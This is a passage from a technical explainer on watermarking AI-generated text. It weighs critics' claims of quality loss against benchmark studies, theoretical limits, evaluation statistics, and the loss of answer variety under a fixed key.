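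Gruber now argues that because developers adopted ordinary randomness to improve the writing and keyed randomness for a different reason, the keyed kind must make the writing at least slightly worse. But a developer's reason for choosing a source of random numbers doesn't affect the words. They depend on the odds, which a distribution-preserving watermark keeps the same on average. Gruber says he is open to being proven wrong and asks why the companies don't show examples. Meta's comparison of 6,000 pairs of answers partly meets that request, but Anthropic's announcement contains no such examples from Claude.

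### Whose interests the words serve

Gruber's second complaint would apply even if the watermark didn't affect quality. He thinks only his own needs should affect text written for him. The technology writer M.G. Siegler likewise objects to manipulating a product's output, even when users don't notice. Comparing marked and unmarked answers can't refute these objections, because they concern what a company owes its users.

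Another commenter on Aaronson's post replied that AI companies already shape every answer for other purposes when they select training data, train models on human feedback, and screen prompts and outputs. Answers therefore departed from Gruber's ideal before watermarking, though he could consistently object to those departures too. A stronger reply is that the user gives up very little. A distribution-preserving watermark replaces a random number, which nobody had chosen for the user's benefit, with a keyed one.

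The remaining cost is that the text carries information about its origin, which can count against the user. Gruber fears that someone who asks Claude to proofread an essay may see the whole essay flagged as machine-written. Anthropic answers that a light edit adds few watermarked words, perhaps too few to detect. Gruber also objects that only the company holds the key, and says that a useful watermark is one anyone can check. Anthropic has promised a public detection service, which would let people check a text without the key. That would partly answer Gruber's objection about secrecy, but not Siegler's objection to altering the output at all.

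### What a detector has to find

The critics' better argument is that any watermark a detector can find must change the odds of what the model writes under the key in use. If text written under that key had exactly the same statistics as unmarked text, no test could tell the two apart.

In *SimpleMark*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that a watermark cannot carry a message, such as a user's identity, without changing the next word's probabilities for at least some keys or messages. If the probabilities matched the model's own for every key and message, the word would be statistically independent of the message, and no decoder could recover even one bit. They also prove that the amount of information a word can carry shrinks to zero as the permitted change in the odds does.

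One of their measures of this change is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. When "grey" alone is green, KGW changes the three words' probabilities by 0.33, 0.46 and 0.13, a distance of 0.46. If a test sees only that word, its probability of flagging marked text can exceed its probability of flagging unmarked text by at most this distance. The table gives the average distance over all keys for the weather example, followed by the distance that remains if the probabilities are averaged over keys first.

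| Rule | Average distance under a single key | Distance after averaging the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| KGW, δ = 2 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| SynthID-Text, one round, two candidates per match | 0.16 | 0 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.62 | 0 |

Gumbel-max preserves the odds exactly when averaged over keys, but changes them the most under a single key. The full SynthID-Text tournament changes them almost as much, since thirty rounds usually leave nearly all the probability on one word. Kim and colleagues prefer the single-key measure because they are concerned with security, and an adversary faces the key in use rather than an average over keys. A chatbot's users also face the key in use, so the single-key measure applies to them too.

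The changes also have to be fairly large for the detector to work on short texts. With half the vocabulary green, a watermark with the bias of Gruber's 51% coin would need about 40,000 tokens to reach the threshold of z = 4.

However, the difference that the theorem proves need not be a loss. Over a varied text, a key's good and bad word choices tend to cancel out, while evidence of the watermark accumulates because the detector knows which word the key favoured each time. The watermark does use up randomness. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that when a text contains very little randomness, the false positive and miss rates of any distribution-preserving watermark add up to nearly 1, about what guessing would give.

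Someone who reads a single answer doesn't need that randomness, but someone who presses the retry button wants a fresh draw, and the key has not changed. The blogger Keyvan (2026) sides with Gruber for this reason in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, and the title of *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) states the same limit on the proofs. The critics' best evidence against distribution-preserving watermarks would therefore come from many answers written under one key.

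### The first benchmarks

Researchers found losses in single answers with green lists as early as 2023. The most careful early study, *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks* (Ajith, Singh and Pruthi, 2024), tested KGW and two related watermarks, EWD and SIR, on three models of about 7 billion parameters: OPT, LLaMA and Mistral. EWD marks text exactly as KGW does but gives more weight to high-entropy words in detection. SIR derives the green list from the meaning of the preceding text.

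To make the comparison fair, they tuned each watermark until the detector caught 75% of 50-token watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate. Among the settings that achieved this, they chose the one that raised perplexity least. The resulting values of δ ranged from 0.86 to 2.13. They then rescaled every score so that the unmarked model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.

| Task | KGW on OPT | KGW on LLaMA | KGW on Mistral | SIR on LLaMA |
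|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Positive or negative review (SST-2) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Short answers from a text (SQuADv2) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Short answers that need reasoning (DROP) | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.29 | 0.69 |
| English to French | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
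| English to German | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The watermarked Mistral's score of 1.29 on DROP suggests that single entries can be noisy, since a watermark is unlikely to improve reading comprehension by 29%. The overall pattern is clearer, with KGW usually lowering scores by 0 to about 15% and SIR lowering them more.

These results revise an earlier version of the same study, *Performance Trade-offs of Watermarking Large Language Models* (2023), which tested only KGW on LLaMA 7B and called the average loss on classification "negligible". Much of the change comes from measuring the loss relative to guessing. In the earlier tests, a δ of 2 with a tenth of the vocabulary green lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 79% to 73%. Guessing scores about 50%, so the watermark removed about a fifth of the model's advantage over guessing.

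The average also hides much worse results for some keys. Classification prompts usually end with the same token, such as the colon after "Answer", and KGW in its simplest form hashes only that token, so every question gets the same green list. If the key makes "Yes" green and "No" red, "Yes" receives the bonus on every question, whatever the right answer. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, the probability of this split is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. Ajith and colleagues found that OPT fell to random guessing on BoolQ for about that share of keys. In the earlier version of their paper, LLaMA dropped from 54% to 12% on a task with three labels under the worst split, which favoured a label that was right in only 6% of cases.

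A provider that keeps one key would impose such a bias on a customer's classifier permanently. Distribution-preserving watermarks, which Ajith and colleagues didn't test, can also cause one if the software draws the label at random. Suppose the prompt always ends with the same words, and Gumbel-max then gives "Yes" a keyed number of 0.9 and "No" 0.3. The classifier will answer "Yes" unless the model gives "No" a probability above 92%. Averaged over keys, accuracy matches that of ordinary sampling, but the customer has only one key. A classifier that always takes the most likely label avoids the problem.

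Watermarking hurt performance less on multiple-choice questions because the options were long, averaging 34 words in HellaSwag. The options contained roughly the same share of green words, so their ranking seldom changed. For short answers, the model's preferred token was usually too far ahead for the bonus to change the answer.

The watermark's bonus has many more chances to change a word in longer texts. The 2023 version reported losses of 15–20% in translation and summarisation. The published version left out summarisation, where the loss had been largest, and put the loss in translation at 5–10% for KGW and EWD and up to 15% for SIR. In one of its examples, a headline describes a member of parliament asking a minister to resign, but in the watermarked LLaMA's French translation the minister herself asks to resign.

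The watermark didn't always make the translation worse. In another sentence, the unmarked model turned a sum of money into "5.3 terabytes", while the version with a δ of 2 correctly gave it in dollars. A δ of 5 did far more damage. The French translation score fell from 0.31 to 0.03, and one translation repeated a single phrase over and over.

Two other early studies reached opposite conclusions. *WaterBench* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reported significant losses for every watermark it tested, with a drop of over 90% on open-ended tasks. Ajith and colleagues criticise its settings because it used a watermark strength that reached the target detection rate without checking whether another strength would do less harm.

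Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), found no significant effect on question answering, mathematics or code, but they used a δ of only 1. They chose not to score models by comparing the likelihoods of fixed options, because a watermark affects only the text that a model generates. Ajith and colleagues later used that method for classification and multiple choice. In Fernandez's later thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), one LLaMA model averaged 19.1 to 19.3 points over six benchmarks with KGW and 20.5 with a watermark of Aaronson's type.

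Better models mostly lost less on these benchmarks, although Gruber's coffee analogy implies that they have more to lose. Fernandez and colleagues found that larger models lost less, and Ajith and colleagues found the same tendency when they compared LLaMA 7B with a 13-billion-parameter version and with its successor, LLaMA 2. SIR's average score rose from 0.79 with LLaMA 7B to 0.86 with the larger version and 0.88 with LLaMA 2. KGW's average barely changed, from 0.92 to 0.94 and 0.93, and its score on DROP fell from 0.86 to 0.81 and 0.79. All of these tasks have reference answers, so they don't measure whether a stronger model also keeps more of its style.

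## The case that the cost depends on scheme and strength, and how it is measured

Many of the researchers who build and compare watermarks treat the loss of quality as a design choice and ask how much a scheme gives up at a given detection rate. On this view, a weak mark can identify long articles without measurable harm, while a mark strong enough to identify a two-sentence answer may do a lot of damage.

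Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, turn this view into an optimisation problem. All the schemes described so far give each candidate word a keyed score, and the detector adds up the scores of the words in a text. The designer therefore wants the software to pick high-scoring words. With no restriction it would always pick the highest-scoring word in the vocabulary, however improbable, and the text would be gibberish. So the designer sets a budget, ε, and solves

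maximise the average score of the chosen word, subject to distortion ≤ ε.

The familiar schemes follow from different definitions of distortion. KGW is the best rule if distortion means the Kullback–Leibler divergence under the key in use, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between each word's new and old probability. Gumbel-max is the best rule, given its type of score, among those that preserve each word's probability on average over keys. Each round of SynthID-Text is the best rule if distortion means the chi-squared distance. Which watermark does the least harm therefore depends partly on how harm is defined. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) had already framed the trade-off as a constrained optimisation, with a method that adapts the watermark's strength so that answers to different prompts are about equally easy to detect.

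### Length in place of strength

A provider can make a watermark gentler if it is willing to wait for longer texts. With half the vocabulary green, the z-score of a text of T tokens, of which a share s are green, simplifies to

z = 2 × (s − 0.5) × √T.

A text that is 60% green reaches the threshold of z = 4 at 400 tokens (2 × 0.1 × 20 = 4), and one that is 70% green reaches it at 100 tokens (2 × 0.2 × 10 = 4). Doubling the surplus of green tokens cuts the required length to a quarter. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 65 green tokens out of 100, for which z = 3, a result that would occur by chance in about one in a thousand unmarked texts.

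If marked texts average 60% green tokens, about half of those with 400 tokens will fall short of the threshold. To catch 95% of marked texts, the detector needs about 790 tokens per text at an average of 60% green, or 190 at 70%.

Suppose every position in a text offered the same choice as the weather sentence, between "overcast" with probability 0.5, "grey" with 0.3 and "damp" with 0.2. The table shows how KGW affects the wording, averaged over all eight ways of colouring the three words.

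| δ | Green words | Tokens needed for an average z of 4 | Probability of "overcast" | Times "overcast" is lost over that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 680 | 0.496 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 65% | 182 | 0.486 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 76% | 59 | 0.459 | 2.4 |

The last column hardly changes. A text becomes detectable once it has lost its likeliest word about two and a half more times than it would by chance, and a weaker watermark spreads those losses over more text. In an article of 680 tokens, a δ of 0.5 would cause two or three such losses, while a δ of 2 would cause 28 and make the watermark far stronger than necessary.

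A weak watermark can be detected only in long text, and the user decides how long the text is. A one-line answer has too few words for the watermark's signal to accumulate.

### What theory allows

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, work out the lowest miss rate that any watermark and detector could achieve together. They require that the detector flag an innocent text with a probability of at most α, whatever that text says. A person might happen to write any given text x, so at most a share α of the possible keys may flag it. If the model writes x with a probability Q(x) greater than α, the excess has to go undetected. Adding up the excess over all possible texts gives the minimum miss rate for a watermark that preserves the model's probabilities:

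minimum miss rate = sum over all texts x of max(Q(x) − α, 0).

A watermark that changes the probabilities can achieve a lower minimum. If it may shift up to a share ε of the total probability from some texts to others, the minimum falls by ε, as long as the other texts can take the added probability and the result stays above zero.

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with the single word "Paris" 95% of the time and spreads the other 5% thinly over many rewordings. With α at 1%, every distribution-preserving watermark must miss at least 94% of the answers. To lower that minimum to 50%, the provider would have to shift 44 percentage points of probability away from "Paris". Low entropy limits detection and makes distortion more damaging, because the probability has to go to answers the model rated unlikely, and for a factual question many of those are wrong.

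In open-ended text, by contrast, even the likeliest sequence has a probability of only 0.5⁷, or 0.8%, after seven choices like the one in the weather sentence. That is below α, so the minimum miss rate is zero with no distortion. KGW with a δ of 2 distorts the odds and still needs about 20 such words to catch half of the marked texts at the same false positive rate.

The gap is so wide partly because the ideal detector is impractical. In an earlier paper by the same group, *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking* (2024), the optimal detector checks whether the text exactly matches the one the key specifies, so changing one word would defeat it. Detectors that add up scores word by word use less of the evidence but still work after light editing. He et al. also stress that their results concern whole texts, while a chatbot writes one token at a time.

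The theorem supports Anthropic's side of the dispute for essays and Gruber's for short factual answers. Designers can still narrow the gap for predictable text, such as program code. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) proves that when the next word is nearly certain, detection depends on how often the key assigns exceptionally high scores. Its HeavyWater scheme draws scores from a distribution that produces such scores more often.

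### Comparing watermarks at the same detection rate

The same setting can produce a watermark that is hard to detect in one model's text and easy to detect in another's. In the medical experiments by Rieff and colleagues, KGW with a δ of 2 was detected in 51.4% of texts from OpenBioLLM-70B and 99.4% of texts from Gemma-3-12B, at a 1% false positive rate. Comparing models at equal δ is therefore a poor way to tell which one tolerates watermarks better. Researchers instead compare quality at matched detectability, meaning they first tune each watermark until the detector catches the same share of texts.

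*WaterBench* made it the basis of a benchmark in 2023. It tested four green-list schemes on two chatbots, Llama2-7B-chat and InternLM-7B-8k. The schemes were the hard and soft versions of KGW, a variant with one fixed green list, and a revision of KGW with different hashing. Each scheme was tuned until the detector, with its threshold at z = 4, caught an average of 95% of watermarked texts across nine tasks. The test was repeated on Llama 2 at 70%. The table shows the results for the soft version of KGW on Llama 2.

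| Type of task | Detected at the 70% setting | Score lost | Detected at the 95% setting | Score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | 0% | 23% | 90% | 57% |
| Long answers to questions | 100% | 9% | 100% | 53% |
| Reasoning and code completion | 41% | 45% | 80% | 47% |
| Summaries | 92% | 13% | 100% | 56% |
| Following open-ended instructions | 95% | 65% | 99% | 99% |

The last row became the best-known result. At the 95% setting, all four schemes cut the score for following instructions by between 96.5% and 99.5% on both models. The score is a win rate, the share of 805 answers that GPT-4 preferred to the corresponding answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Unmarked Llama 2 won 54.7% of the comparisons. With soft KGW, it won 19.0% at the weaker setting and 0.6% at the stronger. Llama 2 thus lost 99% of its wins at the stronger setting, but its quality may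 have fallen by much less, since a modest decline can turn many narrow wins into losses.

The stronger setting is also far stronger than detecting long answers requires. Because the target was an average over all nine tasks, the researchers had to raise the strength until answers of a few words crossed the strict threshold of z = 4. At the weaker setting, the detector already caught every long answer and 95% of the answers to instructions. Ajith and colleagues' criticism that the parameter search didn't look for the least harmful setting also applies here. Still, the fall from 54.7% to 19.0% is real harm, and people saw harm too. The researchers collected 1,500 human votes at the weaker setting, and the win rates were close to those from GPT-4's judgments.

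Comparing schemes at different settings can easily mislead. On Llama 2, the fixed-list variant had the worst overall score at the 70% setting, yet it scored higher there (14.5) than the best scheme did at 95% (11.2). Later designs lose much less under similar conditions. *From Trade-off to Synergy* (2025) reused four of the benchmark's task types and reported losses of 0.87% and 0.96% on two of them for a scheme that combines two kinds of watermark. It also found that losses were smaller on tasks with longer answers.

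Rieff and colleagues matched their watermarks at a detection rate of 99% with 1% false positives. The table gives the percentage of medical exam questions that each model answered correctly at the weakest tested setting that reached this target. It includes KGW, SynthID-Text and a scheme that Gloaguen and colleagues designed to maximise detection within a limit on perplexity.

| Model | Unmarked | KGW | SynthID-Text, four to six candidates per match | Perplexity-limited scheme |
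|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.2 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.4 |
| Phi-4 | 81.5 | 80.3 | 79.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.0 | 90.4 | target not reached | 87.9 |
| UltraMedical-70B | 86.6 | 85.2 | 63.1 | 70.0 |

KGW, the crudest of the three designs, matches or beats the other two on every model here, but these results don't show that it is the least harmful watermark. With two candidates per match, SynthID-Text left UltraMedical's accuracy at 87.0%, but the detection rate was only 67.4%. Reaching 99% detection required more candidates, and going from five to six raised detection from 98.8% to 99.2% while lowering accuracy from 76.8% to 63.1%. The number of candidates can't be adjusted in smaller steps. Gloaguen and colleagues propose a related tournament scheme whose strength varies continuously, which would avoid overshooting the detection target.

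Errors increase differently under KGW and SynthID-Text as the detection rate rises. On Phi-4, a judge model found confidently stated errors in about 12% of unwatermarked answers. With KGW, that share rose steadily from 14.2% at a detection rate of 6% to 21.6% at 99.9%. With SynthID-Text, it stayed near 13.7% while detection rose from 48% to 84%, then jumped to 19.1% at 97% and 25.0% at 99%. A study that reports only one detection rate can make either scheme look better. For this reason, *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) varies the strength of each watermark and plots detection against quality. Fernandez and colleagues plotted such curves for models that rewrite existing text and found that the old Gumbel-max scheme outperformed newer ones under ordinary sampling.

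### What perplexity, accuracy, readers and judge models catch

The quality axis of these plots is usually perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln(p) over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. The unmarked weather sentence has a perplexity of 2.80 at its last word, roughly as if the model were choosing between 2.8 equally likely words. KGW with a δ of 2 raises this to 2.89 because it makes the less likely words appear more often.

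Perplexity is easy to compute and changes predictably with the strength of a green-list mark. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) found that it rises with larger δ and with smaller green lists. But low perplexity doesn't mean good writing. A model that ended every sentence about the weather with "overcast" would have a perplexity of 2.00, lower than the unmarked model's. *WeaveMark* (2026) reports that its test model sometimes copied its own earlier text, which made perplexity artificially low. Perplexity also hides single mistakes because it averages over all tokens. If a 300-token answer names the wrong drug, with a token of probability 0.001 where the right one had 0.9, its perplexity rises by only about 2%.

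Kim and colleagues point out that perplexity combines the entropy of the marked text and its divergence from the model's own probabilities. A watermark can lower the entropy and raise the divergence without changing perplexity. At its weakest setting, the scheme with the perplexity limit picks words so that the expected perplexity of each token equals the unmarked model's. Yet at that setting UltraMedical's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 80.2%, and Phi-4's from 81.5% to 78.8%. In the same experiments, KGW clearly raised Gemma's perplexity without affecting its accuracy. Rieff and colleagues conclude that the size of the change in perplexity poorly predicts harm.

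Gloaguen and colleagues had more encouraging results for their scheme, which offered a better trade-off on Llama-3.1-8B than Gumbel-max or SynthID-Text whether they measured quality by perplexity or benchmark accuracy, though answers to a repeated prompt varied little. The two studies are compatible if models differ as much as the medical table suggests, but the medical results show that perplexity is not enough on its own to measure quality.

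Benchmark accuracy has the advantage of not depending on who marks the answers. Bakshi and colleagues added three accuracy benchmarks to their perplexity measurements because Ajith and colleagues had found that perplexity doesn't reliably predict losses on tasks. But all three benchmarks are multiple choice, so they could miss damage that builds up over a long answer. An answer with the correct letter also counts as correct even if the explanation before it is nonsense, which is why Rieff and colleagues had judge models, checked by physicians, examine the reasoning too.

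Human readers notice awkward phrasing and unhelpful answers that no answer key covers, but they are slow, expensive and inconsistent, and few can spot a wrong dosage. The three annotators in *WaterBench* had a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With 100 answers from each version of the model, a single annotator's win rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That was precise enough to detect the large losses in *WaterBench*, but not a small one.

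A judge model can compare thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few. GPT-4's agreement with the three annotators was 0.64, 0.65 and 0.83, at least as high as their agreement with each other. Judge models have biases, such as favoring whichever answer comes first, so the researchers shuffled the order. A judge can also miss errors if its training didn't cover the facts involved. Rieff and colleagues caution that catching subtle errors takes a judge substantially more capable than the model being tested, and such a judge will be hard to find for the strongest models.

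### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a watermark lowers this to 79%. For a company with a billion users that would be a serious loss, but most tests are too small to find it. If the marked and unmarked versions each answer their own random set of questions, the number of questions needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.79 × 0.21) / 0.01² ≈ 25,600.

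The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it exists. A test with 2,000 questions, the size Rieff and colleagues used, has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or 1.75 percentage points, on each score and about 2.5 points on the difference between two independent scores. It would detect the one-point drop only about one time in eight. Finding "no significant difference" with 2,000 questions therefore rules out a collapse like UltraMedical's but does not rule out a loss of one point. *evalci* (2026), a software library that automates these calculations, cites earlier findings that standard test sets are often too small to detect the effects that papers report.

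Asking both versions the same questions helps a great deal, because some questions are hard for both, and that part of the noise cancels out. What remains are the questions on which the result changes. Suppose the watermark turns 5.5% of the answers from right to wrong and 4.5% from wrong to right. The net loss is still one point, but the test now needs only

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 − 0.01²) / 0.01² ≈ 7,800.

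If only 5% of the results change, 3% for the worse and 2% for the better, about 3,900 questions are enough to detect the net drop of one percentage point. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a paired comparison can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired one can.

Rieff and colleagues paired their runs by prompt and by the seed of the ordinary random generator, so that only the watermark differed. Even so, once the watermark changes one word, every later word may change too, and some answers turn right or wrong by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends sampling several answers to each question to average out this luck. Gumbel-max gives the same answer each time under one key, so each extra sample needs a different key.

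Testing several keys also matters because results vary from key to key. Among Sander and colleagues' five unmasked keys, the standard deviation was 1.6 points. With that much variation, a result from a single key could miss the average by about 3 points, and adding questions would not remove the part of the error that comes from the key. Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 keys for each method, chose the one whose false positives on unmarked text best matched the theory, and then checked the match on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. This is a sensible way to choose a key for detection, but it does not show how the other 49 would have affected quality.

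The temperature also has to match, and it should be the one at which people use the model. Miller warns against lowering it to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between questions. Lowering it would also hide the watermark's effect, since at a temperature of zero Gumbel-max does nothing and KGW changes a word only where its bonus lifts a green word above the model's most likely word.

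Even a large test can be less precise than it looks. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error for Anthropic models on DROP, the reading test on which a watermarked Mistral had seemed to improve, from 0.44 points to 1.34. Running many comparisons also produces false positives. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* compared the perplexity of two versions of KGW at eight settings and found one significant difference, which would happen by chance in about a third of such studies.

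*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. It also describes safeguards from an earlier study of how speeding up a model affects its output. One is to compare two sets of answers from the same unmodified model, where any significant difference must be a false alarm. Another is to include a change known to do harm. For watermarks, this would mean running KGW with a δ of 5 through the same test as a distribution-preserving watermark. If the test can't detect the damage from KGW, its failure to detect any from the distribution-preserving watermark is very weak evidence that there is none.

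## One secret key and many answers: the effect on variety

The proofs for Gumbel-max and the two-candidate tournament average over all possible secret keys, whereas a provider keeps one key for long periods. This matters little to someone who reads a single answer, but someone who asks the same question five times may get five answers generated from the same keyed numbers.

### Three levels of preservation

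Researchers had used "distortion-free" and its variants for several distinct properties, and Dathathri and colleagues sorted these by strength. The two weaker levels are the guarantees for a single word and for a complete response. The strongest, K-sequence non-distortion, covers any series of K responses. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to one prompt x, the strongest property means that

average over keys of P(y₁ and y₂ | x, key) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x),

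which is what two independent draws would give.

If a company tosses one fair coin and reports the result to two callers, each caller hears "heads" half the time, but both always hear the same result. Similarly, a watermark that preserves the probabilities of single responses, but not of several responses together, can make two answers match.

This happens because the keyed numbers depend only on the key and the last few tokens, called the window, so they repeat whenever the window does. Repeated context masking keeps a list of used windows to stop the software from reusing their keyed numbers within a response. In Dathathri and colleagues' algorithm, a setting called K determines how many responses the list covers. At K = 1, the value in most of their experiments, the software clears the list after every response, so a second response to the same prompt starts from the same windows and keyed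 numbers.

A larger K protects the variety of later answers but weakens the watermark. Wherever the next answer repeats a window in memory, it carries no evidence of the watermark, and with an unlimited memory, common phrases would soon stop carrying any. On a busy service, most of the last K responses would belong to other users, so a provider would need a separate memory for each user to help people who retry a prompt.

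### How similar the answers become

Suppose a model gives each of two words a 50% probability, and two answers reach this point after the same four tokens and under the same key. Without a watermark, the answers continue with the same word half the time, but with Gumbel-max they always do. In the tournament, each round in which the two words have different scores shifts the odds towards the word that scores 1. The first such round moves the odds to 75:25. The second moves them to 94:6 if the same word scores 1 again, or to 56:44 if the other word does. The software then picks a word at random using the odds after the last round. The table gives the average over all keys.

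| Rule | Chance that both answers continue with the same word |
|---|---|
| No watermark | 50% |
| SynthID-Text, 1 round | 56% |
| KGW, δ = 2 | 65% |
| SynthID-Text, 10 rounds | 83% |
| SynthID-Text, 30 rounds | 97% |
| Gumbel-max | 100% |

So KGW, which distorts each answer, preserves more variety here than the strongest distribution-preserving settings. Gloaguen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a designer limits only the distortion averaged over keys and then makes the watermark as detectable as possible, the watermark is always deterministic, meaning that the same prompt and key always yield the same text. In their experiments, such watermarks were easier to detect and kept quality better but had very low variety. Limiting the distortion under each key gave more variety but made the watermark harder to detect and reduced quality more.

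The thirty-round tournament isn't quite deterministic, so two marked answers still have a 3% chance of differing at each even choice. Over twenty such choices in a row, they would stay identical a little more than half the time, compared with about once in a million for two unmarked answers. Once the marked answers differ by a word, their windows differ too, until both happen to reach the same phrase again.

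Google's researchers acknowledge the effect in the supplement to Dathathri and colleagues' paper, which Keyvan quotes. They write that marked responses to one prompt resemble each other more than unmarked ones do, and that this "could lower the overall quality" of a system that generates many responses and picks the best. In the paper itself, they report that SynthID-Text keeps more variety than Gumbel-max for the same detectability. Five months before the paper appeared, Google DeepMind (2024) told the public that the watermark did not affect the quality, accuracy, creativity or speed of text generation. That claim is defensible for one answer, but a writer who asks for ten opening lines would reasonably count the variety among them as creativity.

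Keyvan also describes a small test by Natzir Turrado, a technical consultant, who ran SynthID-Text on an open model with the paper's settings. Turrado asked five times for a description of a memorable trip to a coastal town. Four of the five marked answers opened almost identically, with a heart that "still sings" or "dances" at the memory, while three of the unmarked model's answers opened in different ways. The result matches the arithmetic for a thirty-round tournament, but it is an anecdote from one prompt and five answers, and the unmarked model evidently repeated itself a little too.

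Keyvan suspects that the similarity also extends to answers to different prompts, because the same sequence of four tokens leads to the same keyed numbers in any text. Nobody appears to have measured this. The effect should be smaller, since a different prompt usually changes the probabilities for the next word.

### Finding the watermark without the key

If a fixed key changes the odds consistently, a user should be able to detect the change without knowing the key. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) shows that tests can do this reliably and at low cost for the three most popular families of watermark. The tests also detected green-list schemes that use several keys.

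In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) applied the same tests to a model they ran themselves with SynthID-Text. Two of the three tests did not detect the watermark, but the one designed for green lists detected it every time. That test looks for preferences that stay the same whenever the same few tokens come before a choice, which both the tournament and green lists create. Masking makes the test harder to run, because a tester who overestimates the window's length keeps repeating windows, which switches the watermark off. A larger K would make it harder still.

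Jovanović and colleagues found no reliable evidence of a watermark in text from Gemini 1.5's programming interface, which agreed with Google's statement that it marked only text from the Gemini app and website. They didn't test the app or website because their method needs thousands of similar prompts. The method's success shows that text marked under one key can differ statistically from unmarked text, but it doesn't show that people would notice the difference in ordinary use.

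### Voting, picking the best and measuring confidence

Many programs ask a model the same question several times on purpose. The simplest use is a vote. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, the chance that at least three of five independent answers are right is

0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.68.

Five copies of one answer are right only 60% of the time, so voting among them doesn't improve accuracy. On a question the model gets right 40% of the time, voting among five independent answers lowers accuracy to 32%, while copies keep it at 40%. Repetition hurts on questions the model usually gets right and helps on those it usually gets wrong, so the average loss over a whole test can be much smaller than eight points.

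Picking the best of several answers depends even more on variety. A programmer might ask for five versions of a function and keep whichever passes the tests. If each version works 60% of the time, at least one of five independent versions works 99% of the time, but five identical copies succeed only 60% of the time.

This affects users who retry a prompt. Suppose a user dislikes a word that the model chose from two equally likely ones. Without a watermark, a retry that reaches the same point replaces the word half the time. With a thirty-round tournament and an unchanged key, it does so about 3% of the time.

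A program can also use agreement to measure confidence, by asking the question several times and trusting the result if the answers match. Five independent answers from the 60% model all agree only 9% of the time, so the program usually treats the result as uncertain, which is correct. Five copies of one answer always agree, so the program would trust the answer even when it was a guess.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, measured all this except picking the best, using vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. Its default watermark is Gumbel-max with a four-token window and masking within each response. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answer 600 trivia questions and 600 school mathematics problems ten times each. The table shows how often all ten trivia responses were identical and how often the majority answer was right. The agreement score is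 the chance that a correct majority answer has more votes than an incorrect one, and guessing would score 50%.

| Watermark | Trivia: all ten identical | Trivia: majority right | Trivia: agreement score | Mathematics: majority right | Mathematics: agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 57.1% | 83% | 92.8% | 89% |
| Gumbel-max, one key | 100% | 54.7% | 50% | 90.7% | 82% |
| Two keys, used 90% and 10% of the time | 69% | 55.6% | 69% | 91.2% | 87% |
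| Two keys, used equally | 59% | 54.9% | 76% | 92.2% | 89% |

With one key, the vote lost only about two points on each task, but on trivia, agreement among the answers became useless as a sign of confidence. Agreement remained more useful on mathematics, probably because long solutions repeat phrases. Masking switches the watermark off at those repeats, and the ordinary random draws that replace it make the ten solutions diverge.

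Solutions that have diverged can converge again just before the answer. Programs often ask for output in a fixed format, such as JSON, with one field for the reasoning and another for the answer. The same characters always introduce the answer field. If they fill the four-token window, the watermark uses the same keyed numbers at the start of every answer, whatever reasoning came before. Guo and colleagues call this a template funnel. With mathematics problems in JSON, the majority vote fell from 92.8% to 88.3% and the agreement score from 91% to 76%.

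How often funnelled answers match depends on how much their probabilities differ. If the total variation distance between the probabilities from two lines of reasoning is 0.2, Gumbel-max picks the same word at least (1 − 0.2)/(1 + 0.2) = 67% of the time. Adding a random string to each prompt doesn't prevent this, because the window no longer contains the prompt by the time the model reaches the answer. In the trivia test, 81% of the short-answer requests still produced ten identical responses when each prompt had such a string.

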